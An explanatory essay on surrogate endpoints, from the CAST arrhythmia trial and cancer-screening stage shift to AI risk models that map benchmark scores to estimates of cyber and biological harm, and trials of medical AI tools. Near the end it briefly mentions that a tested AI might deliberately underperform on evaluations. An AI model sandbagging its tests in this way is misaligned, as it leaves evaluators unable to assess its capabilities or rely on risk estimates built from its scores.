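Sometimes a treatment improves the surrogate and makes the outcome worse, even though improvements in the two normally go together. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox, and the standard example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats.

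The CAST investigators first tried the drugs on 2,309 patients. They then randomised only the 1,727 whose extra heartbeats the drugs had suppressed, so they already knew the drugs worked on the surrogate. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide (7.7%) died during an average follow-up of 10 months, compared with 22 of the 725 taking a placebo (3.0%). The investigators stopped that part of the trial. *NEJM Journal Watch* (1991) reports a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo.

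*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that together rule out the paradox. Here higher values of the surrogate S and the outcome Y are better, and the subscripts 1 and 0 mean with and without treatment.

- P(Y > y | S = s) rises with s in both groups. Patients with a better surrogate do better.
- P(S₁ > s) ≥ P(S₀ > s) for every s. Treatment improves the surrogate, or at least doesn't worsen it, across its whole range.
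- P(Y₁ > y | S₁ = s) ≥ P(Y₀ > y | S₀ = s) for every s. Among patients with the same surrogate value, those with treatment do at least as well as those without.

The last condition is weaker than Prentice's second criterion because it allows treatment to have extra benefits but not extra harms. If the other two conditions held in CAST, this one must have failed.

Proof that the surrogate affects the outcome isn't enough either. *Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) points out that a treatment can do harm even when it improves the surrogate on average and improving the surrogate improves the outcome on average. This can happen if the treatment improves the surrogate in people for whom that improvement makes the outcome worse.

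Suppose doctors would diagnose 100 late-stage cancers without screening. Screening catches 20 slow-growing ones early, but these kill 10% of patients whether they are found early or late. Some people with negative results ignore their symptoms, so 10 fast-growing cancers that doctors would have found early reach a late stage, where they kill 90% of patients instead of 50%. Late-stage cancers fall from 100 to 90, but four more people die.

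### Comparing effects across trials

Data on individual patients can't show whether a surrogate can replace the outcome, so statisticians compare whole trials, a method called trial-level validation. They plot each past trial as a point, with its effect on the surrogate along one axis and its effect on the outcome along the other. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial should predict the effect on the outcome.

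Some surrogates reliably predict a treatment's effect on the outcome. Buyse and colleagues report that, in trials of drugs given after surgery for HER2-positive breast cancer, effects on survival without recurrence explained 85% of the variation in effects on overall survival. But a surrogate can become less reliable over time. In advanced bowel cancer, the time before the tumour grew was an almost perfect surrogate for survival in 10 early trials (R² 0.98), when patients had few options after a first treatment failed. In a later analysis of 22 trials, when more treatments were available, R² was 0.46.

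Even when R² is high, we still need to know how large an effect on the surrogate a new trial must show. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure, the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a real benefit. Suppose past trials imply that each 1% fall in late-stage cancer cuts deaths by 0.8%, and that the prediction for a new trial could be wrong by 12 percentage points either way. A 10% fall in late-stage cancer then predicts anything from 20% fewer deaths to 4% more. A 15% fall predicts anything from 24% fewer deaths to no change, so the threshold is 15%. A new trial also measures its effect on the surrogate with some error, so the least favourable end of the confidence interval for that effect should pass the threshold.

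### Fifty-seven screening trials

Rebolj and colleagues carried out the largest analysis of this kind for cancer screening. They found 57 randomised trials that reported both late-stage cancer and deaths, which gave 61 comparisons between a screened and a control group. On average, late-stage cancer was 13% lower and deaths from the cancer 12% lower with screening.

The correlation between the effect on the number of cancers found late and the effect on deaths was 0.69 (95% interval 0.47 to 0.84). It was 0.58 for bowel cancer, 0.79 for breast cancer and 0.91 for lung cancer. Using the share of cancers found late instead of the number lowered the overall correlation to 0.30. A correlation of 0.69 corresponds to an R² of 0.47, so more than half of the variation in effects on deaths remains unexplained, although some of that is chance.

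The researchers also used the interval for the effect on late-stage cancer to predict the effect on deaths. In 56 of the 61 comparisons, the estimated effect on deaths fell inside that interval, but many trials were small and had wide intervals, which made this agreement easier to achieve. Only 14 of the 57 trials reported late-stage cancer after screening ended but before the main result on deaths, which is when a surrogate would be most useful.

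The surrogate failed most clearly in a trial of liver cancer screening in Qidong, China. Late-stage cancer was 46% lower in the group with more screening, but deaths were no lower (relative risk 1.01, 0.81 to 1.29). Fewer than 10% of patients in either group survived for two years, so finding the cancer at an earlier stage did little to help them. This case isn't entirely clear, though, because the trial's investigators used individual records to estimate a 17% fall in deaths, and the interval included no effect. Leaving the trial out raises the overall correlation to 0.78.

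#### Cancers and tests without trials

The 57 trials cover nine types of cancer. The review's three trials of screening for several cancers at once had fewer than 800 participants in total. Seven of the 12 cancer types in NHS-Galleri's primary endpoint have no trial of their own in the review: lymphoma, myeloma, and cancers of the pancreas, stomach, oesophagus, bladder and anus.

For these cancers, the correlation gives some reason to expect that a fall in late-stage cases would prevent deaths, provided that patients diagnosed early live longer. We can't use it to calculate how many deaths would be prevented. A similar problem arises when a new test for a familiar cancer finds different tumours than the old tests did, as a blood test may. Rebolj and colleagues conclude that their data don't show that late-stage cancer can reliably replace deaths as the outcome for all cancers.

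### The same stage shift, different numbers of lives

As in the English model of Galleri, equal falls in late-stage cancer don't prevent equal numbers of deaths, even if the stage-shift assumption is true for every cancer. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, set out a model from which this formula follows:

fall in deaths = fall in late-stage cancer × L(F_L − F_E) / (L·F_L + E·F_E)

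Both falls are percentages. L and E are the numbers of late and early cancers without screening, and F_L and F_E are the shares of patients in each group who die of the cancer. The table shows the formula's results for inputs that Sasieni and colleagues chose to resemble past trials, but survival has since improved for many of these cancers.

| Cancer | Die if diagnosed late | Die if diagnosed early | Lives saved per 100 cancers moved | Fall in deaths from a 20% fall in late-stage cancer |
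|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 90% | 10% | 80 | 17% |
| Prostate | 28% | 4% | 24 | 12% |
| Ovary | 70% | 25% | 45 | 11% |
| Bowel | 65% | 20% | 45 | 11% |
| Breast | 40% | 10% | 30 | 10% |
| Liver | 95% | 85% | 10 | 1% |

Owens, Gulati and Etzioni (2022), in *Stage Shift as an Endpoint in Cancer Screening Trials*, made the same argument with their own formula. They found that for some cancers, even a large stage shift is unlikely to reduce deaths. In published trials of breast, lung, ovarian and prostate screening, they also found that predicted reductions in deaths did not consistently match the actual ones. Chance could explain part of the mismatch, since many trials measure deaths imprecisely.

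The differences between cancers matter most for MCED tests, because their trials add different cancers together.

### Why two earlier reviews disagreed

Two 2024 meta-analyses reached different conclusions from largely the same trials. Dai and colleagues analyzed 33 trials and found compelling evidence for using late-stage cancer as an endpoint. In *Cancer Stage Compared With Mortality as End Points in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Feng, Zahed and colleagues analyzed 39 trials and judged this endpoint suitable for some cancers but not others.

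Rebolj and colleagues trace much of the disagreement to the definition of "late". Feng and colleagues tried to define it as stages III and IV for every cancer. But few breast cancers reach those stages, and in the screened group, a disproportionate share of those that do are in women who skip their appointments. Much of the benefit of mammography probably came from finding fewer cancers at stage II. Dai and colleagues counted stage II breast cancer as late and found a stronger relationship. They also used the latest available data on deaths, while Feng and colleagues used earlier data. Both teams based their conclusions on the central estimates and paid little attention to the width of the intervals.

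The results for single cancers show that such estimates can be unreliable. Feng and colleagues estimated the slope, the percentage fall in deaths for each 1% fall in late-stage cancer, at 1.15 for ovarian cancer, 0.75 for lung, 0.40 for bowel, 0.28 for breast and −3.58 for prostate. Taken literally, the negative slope means that preventing late-stage prostate cancer increases deaths.

### A correlation that chance can create

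Two papers from 2026 argue that the method itself is unsound. In *Bias in Meta‐Analytic Modeling of Surrogate Endpoints in Cancer Screening Trials*, Long, Roy and colleagues (2026) simulated sets of ten trials, fitted a line through each set and repeated this 100 times. When no real relationship exists, a sound test should find a significant slope in about 5% of sets.

| True effects of screening | People per group | Average slope | Sets with a significant slope |
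|---|---|---|---|
| None on stage or deaths | 20,000 | 0.93 | 94% |
| 12.5% fewer late-stage cancers, same deaths | 20,000 | 0.96 | 86% |
| Vary between trials, but unrelated to each other | 20,000 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Vary between trials, but unrelated to each other | 100,000 | 0.12 | 7% |

The false slope arises because the same patients contribute to both measurements. In the first simulation, each group has about 400 late-stage cancers, which kill 75% of patients, and 200 early ones, which kill 10%, for a total of about 320 deaths. Screening has no effect, but if the screened group has 20 fewer late-stage cancers by chance, it will also have about 15 fewer deaths. These reductions of 5% in late-stage cancers and 4.7% in deaths give a slope of 0.94.

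Long and colleagues prove that the errors are always correlated in this way when late-stage patients are more likely to die than early-stage ones, which is true of practically any cancer. Giving large trials more weight, as Rebolj and colleagues did, doesn't solve the problem. The bias shrinks when trials are large and the true effect of screening varies among them.

For ovarian cancer, for example, Feng and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 from four comparisons, two of them from UKCTOCS. Long and colleagues plotted the margin of error for each comparison. Two were compatible with no effect on either late-stage cancer or deaths, and a third with no effect on deaths. The fourth came from a small trial with 27 deaths.

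Sasieni and colleagues simulated trials to see what correlation a surrogate of known quality would produce. In some trials, stage accounts for the whole effect of screening on deaths (a valid surrogate), and in others, screening reduces late-stage cancer but prevents no deaths (an invalid one). The table compares the average correlations from these simulations with the correlations from real trials.

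| | Real trials (Rebolj and colleagues) | Simulated, valid surrogate | Simulated, invalid surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel | 0.58 (0.27 to 0.93) | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Breast | 0.79 (0.49 to 0.94) | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Lung | 0.91 (0.84 to 0.96) | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| All cancers | 0.69 (0.47 to 0.84) | 0.61 | 0.41 |

A useless surrogate for lung cancer would therefore produce a higher correlation than a perfect one for breast cancer. The real correlations are mostly closer to the valid column, which is mildly encouraging. But the comparison is rough, because the simulations copied a different set of trials and didn't weight them, and the interval for bowel cancer includes both simulated values.

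The fitted line was more informative than the correlation. Sasieni and colleagues used it to predict how a 15% fall in late-stage cancer would affect deaths, much as in the threshold method. The least favourable end of the interval averaged 7% fewer deaths with a valid surrogate and 3% more deaths with an invalid one. This difference distinguished valid from invalid surrogates in all but the liver cancer simulations.

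The simulations also show why one disappointing trial can't prove a surrogate invalid. When screening worked and the surrogate was valid, 76% of simulated trials found a significant fall in late-stage cancer, but only 37% found a significant fall in deaths.

### Checking the causal steps

A line that fits past trials well can still give wrong predictions when circumstances change. Sasieni and colleagues imagine a set of trials that differ only in how many people in the screened group attend. Screening prevents more deaths in the trials with higher attendance, so attendance looks like an excellent surrogate. They then imagine a trial with excellent attendance in a health service so overloaded that many people never receive their results and the others wait months for a diagnostic appointment. Screening finds no cancer before it causes symptoms, so nobody benefits.

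They therefore propose checking each step between screening and survival directly. Before a trial starts, researchers would use registry data to check whether early-stage patients survive much better than late-stage patients and whether late-stage cancers cause a substantial share of deaths. They would also run the new test on newly diagnosed patients in an unscreened population, then follow them to see whether the cancers it detects are deadlier than others at the same stage. If so, the trial should replace the count of late-stage cancers with predicted deaths, calculated from each cancer's stage and whether the test can detect it. Once a pilot programme is running, researchers would compare survival by stage and screening history, and watch for delays or poorer treatment.

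The paper proposes tentative thresholds, which it describes as arbitrary. One is that detectable cancers should have less than 1.2 times the death rate of undetectable ones at the same stage. One scenario in the GRAIL-funded cost-effectiveness model used a ratio of 1.5, based on patient data. If that is about right, the reduction in late-stage cancer alone would overstate Galleri's effect on deaths.

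Sasieni is the lead statistician of NHS-Galleri and a paid member of GRAIL's scientific advisory board, so he has an interest in stage-based endpoints being accepted. The proposal still requires more than a correlation. Its main weakness is that the early checks, like the English model's scenarios, use only cancers that doctors found without screening. Comparisons in a pilot programme would include cancers found by screening, but people who accept screening differ from those who don't. The proposal therefore requires longer follow-up of the randomised groups.

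### Conditions for any surrogate

The same reasoning applies to any measure that stands in for an outcome, including a score on an AI evaluation. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* lists three questions from the statistician Tyler VanderWeele about other routes to harm, confounding and whether the surrogate improves in the right people. Together with the problem of people reacting to the surrogate, they give four conditions for predicting the direction of an effect:

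- Changing the surrogate changes the outcome. It isn't enough that some third factor drives both.
- The intervention does no harm by another route that could outweigh the benefit.
- The surrogate improves in people whose outcome depends on it.
- Nobody responds to the change in the surrogate in a way that cancels the benefit.

Predicting the size of the effect takes more:

- A given value of the surrogate carries the same risk with the intervention as without it, or researchers have measured the difference and corrected for it.
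- Evidence from similar interventions, in similar conditions, shows how much the outcome changes when the surrogate does. The analysis has to allow for chance errors that affect both measurements.
- The improvement in the surrogate is large enough to predict a real benefit even at the unfavourable end of its margin of error.

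## How do AI risk models turn a test score into an estimate of harm?

AI developers already use test scores as surrogates for harm. If tests show that a model's abilities exceed a level they chose in advance, called a capability threshold, they add safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes how several firms choose tests for cyberattacks. The firms map the ways an attack could lead to extreme harm, then test models for the abilities an attacker would need.

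*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, by the French non-profit SaferAI, quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds. A model crosses it by giving novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Novices here are people with a basic technical background in the field, and the assistance counts only if it exceeds what the tools of 2021 could offer. *AI and Biological Risk* describes a similar threshold at Anthropic for substantial help to novices.

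The threshold is based on uplift, so it is closer to harm than a raw score is. But it includes no estimate of how many novices would try to make a weapon, how many would succeed or how many people would die. A developer that bases its safeguards on the threshold assumes that models above it carry enough extra risk to justify the safeguards, and that models below it don't.

That can still be a sensible precaution, because a developer can apply a threshold before anyone agrees on those figures. But as SaferAI points out, a developer that has never estimated the harm can't later tell whether its safeguards have reduced it enough.

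A risk model combines test scores, expert judgement and other data to estimate how often harm occurs and how large it is. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into building detailed scenarios and estimating the risk in each.

### A simple version

The simplest risk model multiplies three numbers:

expected damage per year = attempts per year × probability of success × damage per success

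Suppose criminals attempt an attack 10 times a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success causes £50 million of damage. The expected damage is £10 million a year. If a new AI model raises the success rate to 6%, expected damage rises to £30 million, so the AI adds £20 million a year.

Records of past attacks could supply the first three numbers, but if the AI model isn't out yet, someone has to infer the 6% from test scores. If experts who see the scores think the new rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%, the extra damage could range from zero to £90 million.

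Whether that range is too wide depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard costs £15 million a year and would prevent all the extra damage. It is worth the money if AI raises the success rate to at least 5%. The test scores are useful for this decision only if they help the experts judge whether the new rate will be above or below 5%.

### One step of one attack

SaferAI has built the closest AI counterpart to the screening models. Its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), covered a single step in a cyberattack. The researchers imagined a criminal group that had tricked its way into a large company's systems. They asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed in creating and installing malicious software, depending on how well its AI model scored on the Cybench benchmark.

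The Cybench benchmark is a standard set of 40 hacking puzzles. It lists how long the fastest human team took to solve each one, a rough measure of difficulty. The researchers picked five puzzles that had taken between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success with the AI's help, assuming that this was the hardest puzzle the AI could solve. They knew that forecasters in another study had put the chance without AI at 25%. They had 15 minutes per puzzle to make, discuss and revise their estimates.

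The experts put the chance at 30% to 35% with the AI models of the time, and at 40% to 65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. These figures come from very few people. Nine experts attended, but two left halfway through and the researchers excluded two who had misunderstood the question, leaving five for the harder puzzles.

Those five experts disagreed sharply. They had worked in two separate groups. For the second-hardest puzzle, the three in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, while both experts in the other gave 33%. The average of all five estimates is 48%.

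The first group thought that an AI able to solve such puzzles would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The second thought the puzzles were too self-contained, because real malicious software involves many connected problems. It also thought that few criminals know how to use AI well. Both groups started from the same assumed score, so measuring the AI's puzzle-solving more precisely would not have settled their disagreement. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and conclude that more puzzles of this kind wouldn't close it.

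The puzzles came in order of difficulty, which may also have affected the estimates. Some experts said they felt drawn to raise their estimate with each puzzle. One expert instead lowered theirs from 45% for the second puzzle to 40% for the third, which had taken people longer but seemed more tedious than creative.

### From one step to annual damage

Later in 2025, SaferAI extended the method to the whole path from attack to damage. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, explain the method, and Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, apply it to nine kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by governments. It has six steps:

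1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into factors that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate every factor without AI, using incident data and case studies.
4. Choose a benchmark for each factor.
5. Ask experts how the factor would change as AI gets better at the benchmark.
6. Combine the answers in a simulation.

The factors are the same as in the simple version, except that the number of attempts is split in two:

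expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

This split separates two effects of AI, which could attract new criminals or help existing ones attack more often. The researchers also divide the probability of success into the steps an attacker has to complete, such as getting into a network and moving through it. They estimate the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, then multiply these probabilities, so small gains compound. The rise from 2% to 6% in the invented example could come from three steps whose probabilities go from 50% to 60%, 20% to 25% and 20% to 40%.

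#### The experts' estimates

The researchers considered more than 20 cybersecurity benchmarks and chose two, Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench uses 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. Neither benchmark measures how well an AI deceives people, although deception is central to several of the scenarios. The estimates for steps that involve deception therefore depend on how well the AI hacks software.

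Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached agreed to take part. They estimated the factors for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock or steal a company's data and demand payment. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, a full set was 50 estimates per expert. For each estimate, experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers and estimated everything again. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one scenario costs about $10,000 and takes eight weeks.

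For the other eight scenarios, the researchers replaced the experts with an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered in the roles of five different specialists. A human expert checked the results for implausible values. On the ransomware scenario, which the human experts had also estimated, the AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average. But its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These differences multiply, so the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk could be more than ten times the AI's.

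The AI also sometimes predicted less risk from a model that could solve a harder task, even though it had been told that such a model could solve all the easier ones too. Most of SaferAI's results therefore depend on one AI model's inconsistent judgement of what another's test score means.

#### The simulation and its results

The simulation estimates annual damage. Each run picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values together. The simulation was run for three levels of AI: none, the best available in late 2025, and a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks.

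In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 raised expected damage, and the hypothetical model raised it further. In some of the seven, the increase came mainly from more attacks, and in others from attacks that succeeded more often or did more damage.

In the remaining two scenarios, espionage by governments and ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of late 2025 seemed to reduce the damage. One reason was that the AI estimator expected such tools to slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The other was an artefact of how the simulation handles ranges. For quantities, the researchers calculate the average as:

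average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the most likely number of attackers without AI is 20, with a range of 10 to 100. The average is about 32, because the range extends much further above 20 than below it. If the estimator also gives 20 as the most likely number with AI, but with a range of 15 to 25, the average is 20. Expected damage then falls by more than a third, even though the most likely number hasn't changed. Murray and colleagues found that the AI estimator often gave ranges that were too narrow and too symmetrical.

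They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts pinpoint where they disagree and help defenders and test designers set priorities. For example, the ransomware estimates changed much more with BountyBench scores than with Cybench scores, perhaps because BountyBench's tasks are harder and more realistic.

### Asking for the total instead

In the comments on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, one critic argued that it would be more accurate to show experts what a new AI model can do and ask them to estimate the total damage directly. A fixed formula leaves out reactions that experts would consider, such as more criminals taking up a profitable kind of attack or companies strengthening their defences after heavy losses. It also hides disagreement when experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total.

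SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that older research on expert judgement favours breaking a problem down. It also said that experts who disagree about a total may be imagining different scenarios. But it hasn't compared the two approaches, and hopes to use both in future.

#### The virology test

Forecasters have used the direct approach for biological risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled general forecasters estimated the risk that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a certain level of ability by early 2026.

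In one of these scenarios, the experts considered what would happen if an AI matched the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. The test has 322 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. Researchers developed it with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*.

| Scenario | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
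|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the top team on the virology test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards include protecting AI models against misuse and requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. As the last two rows show, the experts thought the same capability could carry about three times as much risk without these safeguards as with them.

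Taken at face value, the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year (1.2% of 100,000). Most participants thought AI wouldn't match the top team until after 2030. But the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it had matched the top team by April 2025, within months of the survey.

The risk was not necessarily 1.5% from then on. The experts were imagining an AI that reached this level years sooner than most of them expected. Some may have assumed that it would also have improved quickly in other ways, such as guiding hands-on laboratory work. If o3 reached the score without those other abilities, it would pose less risk than the AI they had in mind. But experts who underestimated how fast AI was improving may also have underestimated what it could do with such knowledge. Their mistake about timing is a reason to doubt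 the 1.5%, but it doesn't show whether that estimate is too high or too low.

#### Between the two approaches

Other researchers start from a specific capability and estimate the damage it would add. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2025) asked respondents to suppose that an AI capability relevant to attacks with worms, malicious programs that spread by themselves, had become widely available. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled, and expected annual damage rose two- to fivefold. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) estimated annual deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers, and asked six specialists and five forecasters for their own low, middle and high estimates.

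### How the uncertainty compares with screening models

SaferAI's models account for more of their uncertainty than the Galleri models do. SaferAI's simulation varies the models' weakest step, from test score to attackers' success, in every run. The company-funded probabilistic analysis of Galleri kept the stage-shift assumption fixed, even though it is the weakest part of those models.

| | Galleri models | SaferAI's models |
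|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Cancer registries | Incident data and expert review |
| Test result | Cancers detected at each stage | Hardest task an AI can solve |
| Weakest link | From earlier stage to survival | From score to attackers' success |
| Basis for that link | Survival of patients diagnosed without the test | Experts' judgement |
| Varied in the simulation? | No | Yes |

The ranges are wider partly because SaferAI had little data. Screening modellers could start from survival records, but nobody has comparable records of how often criminals succeed using an AI with a given score.

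Experts' ranges are also only as reliable as their judgment of their own uncertainty. An expert whose best guess is far from everyone else's should usually give a wide range. Murray and colleagues checked this by correlating the width of each expert's ranges with the distance of their best guesses from the group average. The correlation averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8, so some experts were far from the others without being noticeably less certain. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the figure without it, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

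#### What the simulation holds fixed

The simulation varies the model's numbers but not its structure. It assumes that the factors don't influence one another, so a higher success rate doesn't attract more attackers. In the invented example, if the 6% success rate doubled the number of attempts, AI would add £50 million of harm a year instead of £20 million.

Other fixed assumptions could make the estimates too high. One is that defenders don't improve their defences as AI gets better. Another is that attackers have full access to the AI's abilities, as if safeguards didn't exist. The researchers note that people often get around safeguards, and they could add a factor for access later.

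The models also treat the test score as correct. If testers fail to draw out everything an AI can do, or the AI deliberately underperforms, every estimate based on its score will be too low. This is a shared cause of error, like fast tumour growth in the screening models. Murray and colleagues expect that including this possibility would matter more than any other input.

The method also handles rare disasters poorly. The experts gave ranges for average damage, not for the worst possible attack, and a few enormous losses can account for much of the average. Murray and colleagues think their method probably underestimates the total risk in such cases, and they recommend modelling extreme events separately.

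#### A narrow interval around a wide disagreement

The virology forecasts are medians of experts' estimates, not results from a simulation. The Forecasting Research Institute published a 95% confidence interval around each median, but that interval shows how much the median might change with a different sample of experts, not how uncertain the risk is. The margin of error for survival at stage II has the same limitation.

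The spread of individual forecasts is more informative. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports a later survey by the institute that asked 77 forecasters about a similar outbreak in 2028. The median forecast was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter put it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

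### Has anyone checked the estimates against events?

SaferAI has not yet compared its models with real incidents, but says it needs to. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a September paper based on a workshop, still describes a "critical need" for methods that connect AI capabilities to harm.

Researchers have so far checked the estimates in other ways. SaferAI gave one expert reviewer twelve probabilities, including three it had falsified, and the reviewer objected to all three. This suggests that the reviewer was paying attention and could spot a badly wrong figure, but all twelve probabilities were for attacks without AI. The researchers also compared human estimates with the AI's, though they acknowledge that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

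Cybercrime is common enough that predictions about it can be tested against real attacks. One of SaferAI's models predicts that, once AI can solve every task in BountyBench, each ransomware group will carry out many more attacks that both lock and steal data. The increase should be large enough for security companies to notice, and the model needs revising if it doesn't appear. Even if it does appear, AI may not be the only cause, because criminals' methods and AI models are both changing quickly. Halstead and Righetti's forecast for 2026 can also soon be compared with actual damage, but that will test their conditional estimate only if the capability did become widely available.

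Large human-caused epidemics are too rare for such a test. If the annual risk of one is 0.3%, the chance of ten years without one is 97%, and if the risk is 1.5%, the chance is 86%. Even if none occurred, it would take nearly 250 years of data to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. Biosecurity researchers therefore can't wait for enough epidemics to check their estimates, whereas cancer researchers can eventually measure deaths instead of late-stage incidence.

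Researchers can check the intermediate steps in an AI risk model, and have checked one. Before a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, the median forecaster in Parry and colleagues' survey expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete the three main tasks, but only 5.2% did. After seeing the results, the forecasters who answered a second survey lowered their median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak from 0.3% to 0.2%.

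## Do high test scores predict what happens when people use AI?

SaferAI's experts had to guess how much a model with a given score would help an attacker. For less dangerous tasks, researchers can measure this help directly in randomised trials. Some teams have also tested the model alone on the same task, which shows how much of its ability people can use. People usually achieved less than expected from the model's score, but the gap varied widely between tasks. In breast screening, doctors found more cancers with AI than without it.

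### Assessing symptoms at home

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots help people without medical training assess a symptom. In 2024, 1,298 British adults read scenarios written by doctors, such as one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use either one of three chatbots or whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge.

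The researchers also gave each model the full scenario and asked it the same questions. The table shows how often at least one relevant condition came up.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

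People using the models named a relevant condition in about a third of cases at most, compared with the roughly 95% predicted by the models' scores alone. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13), which implies a rate of no more than about 48%. When deciding what to do, participants with a model were right in at most 44% of cases, about the same as the control group, while the models alone were right in 56%.

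The rate fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, partly because participants left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message was incomplete. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Of the conditions participants then listed, 39% were right, so participants were barely better than chance at picking the right suggestions.

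The scores may not even rank the models correctly. Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, although the margins of error are wide enough that the order could be due to chance.

Exam questions skip the stage at which much of the information went missing, because their writers have already gathered the details that a doctor would have to ask a patient for. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". It cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses, based on the referral letter and the patient's own account, matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Asking the right questions is therefore a large part of diagnosis.

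Bean and colleagues tried two cheaper ways to predict their results. First, they tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic where participants using it scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with an AI playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than people did.

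The participants weren't ill, and someone with a real headache may describe it more fully than someone who has only read about one. The trial therefore measures how well people use a chatbot for an imagined illness, which only approximates real use.

### Advising health workers

Trained staff know better which facts matter, and a model can read their notes directly. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool based on GPT-4o in 16 Kenyan clinics. The tool commented automatically on what clinicians entered in a patient's record. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree, to work with or without the tool, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

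*AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of about 40,000 visits in the same network of clinics, found that clinicians with an almost identical tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In the trial, experts also gave higher ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans written by clinicians who had the tool, and the odds that their plans were appropriate were 1.71 times as high.

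Patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the uncertainty interval ranged from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably reversed the direction because the two groups saw very different numbers of patients at some clinics. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more, so the tool may have a modest benefit that the trial was too small to detect. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients, a problem familiar to screening researchers.

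Experts judged 92% of 1,000 serious warnings from the tool to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, so poor advice doesn't explain the weak result. Clinicians followed only 20% of the warnings in full and ignored 23%.

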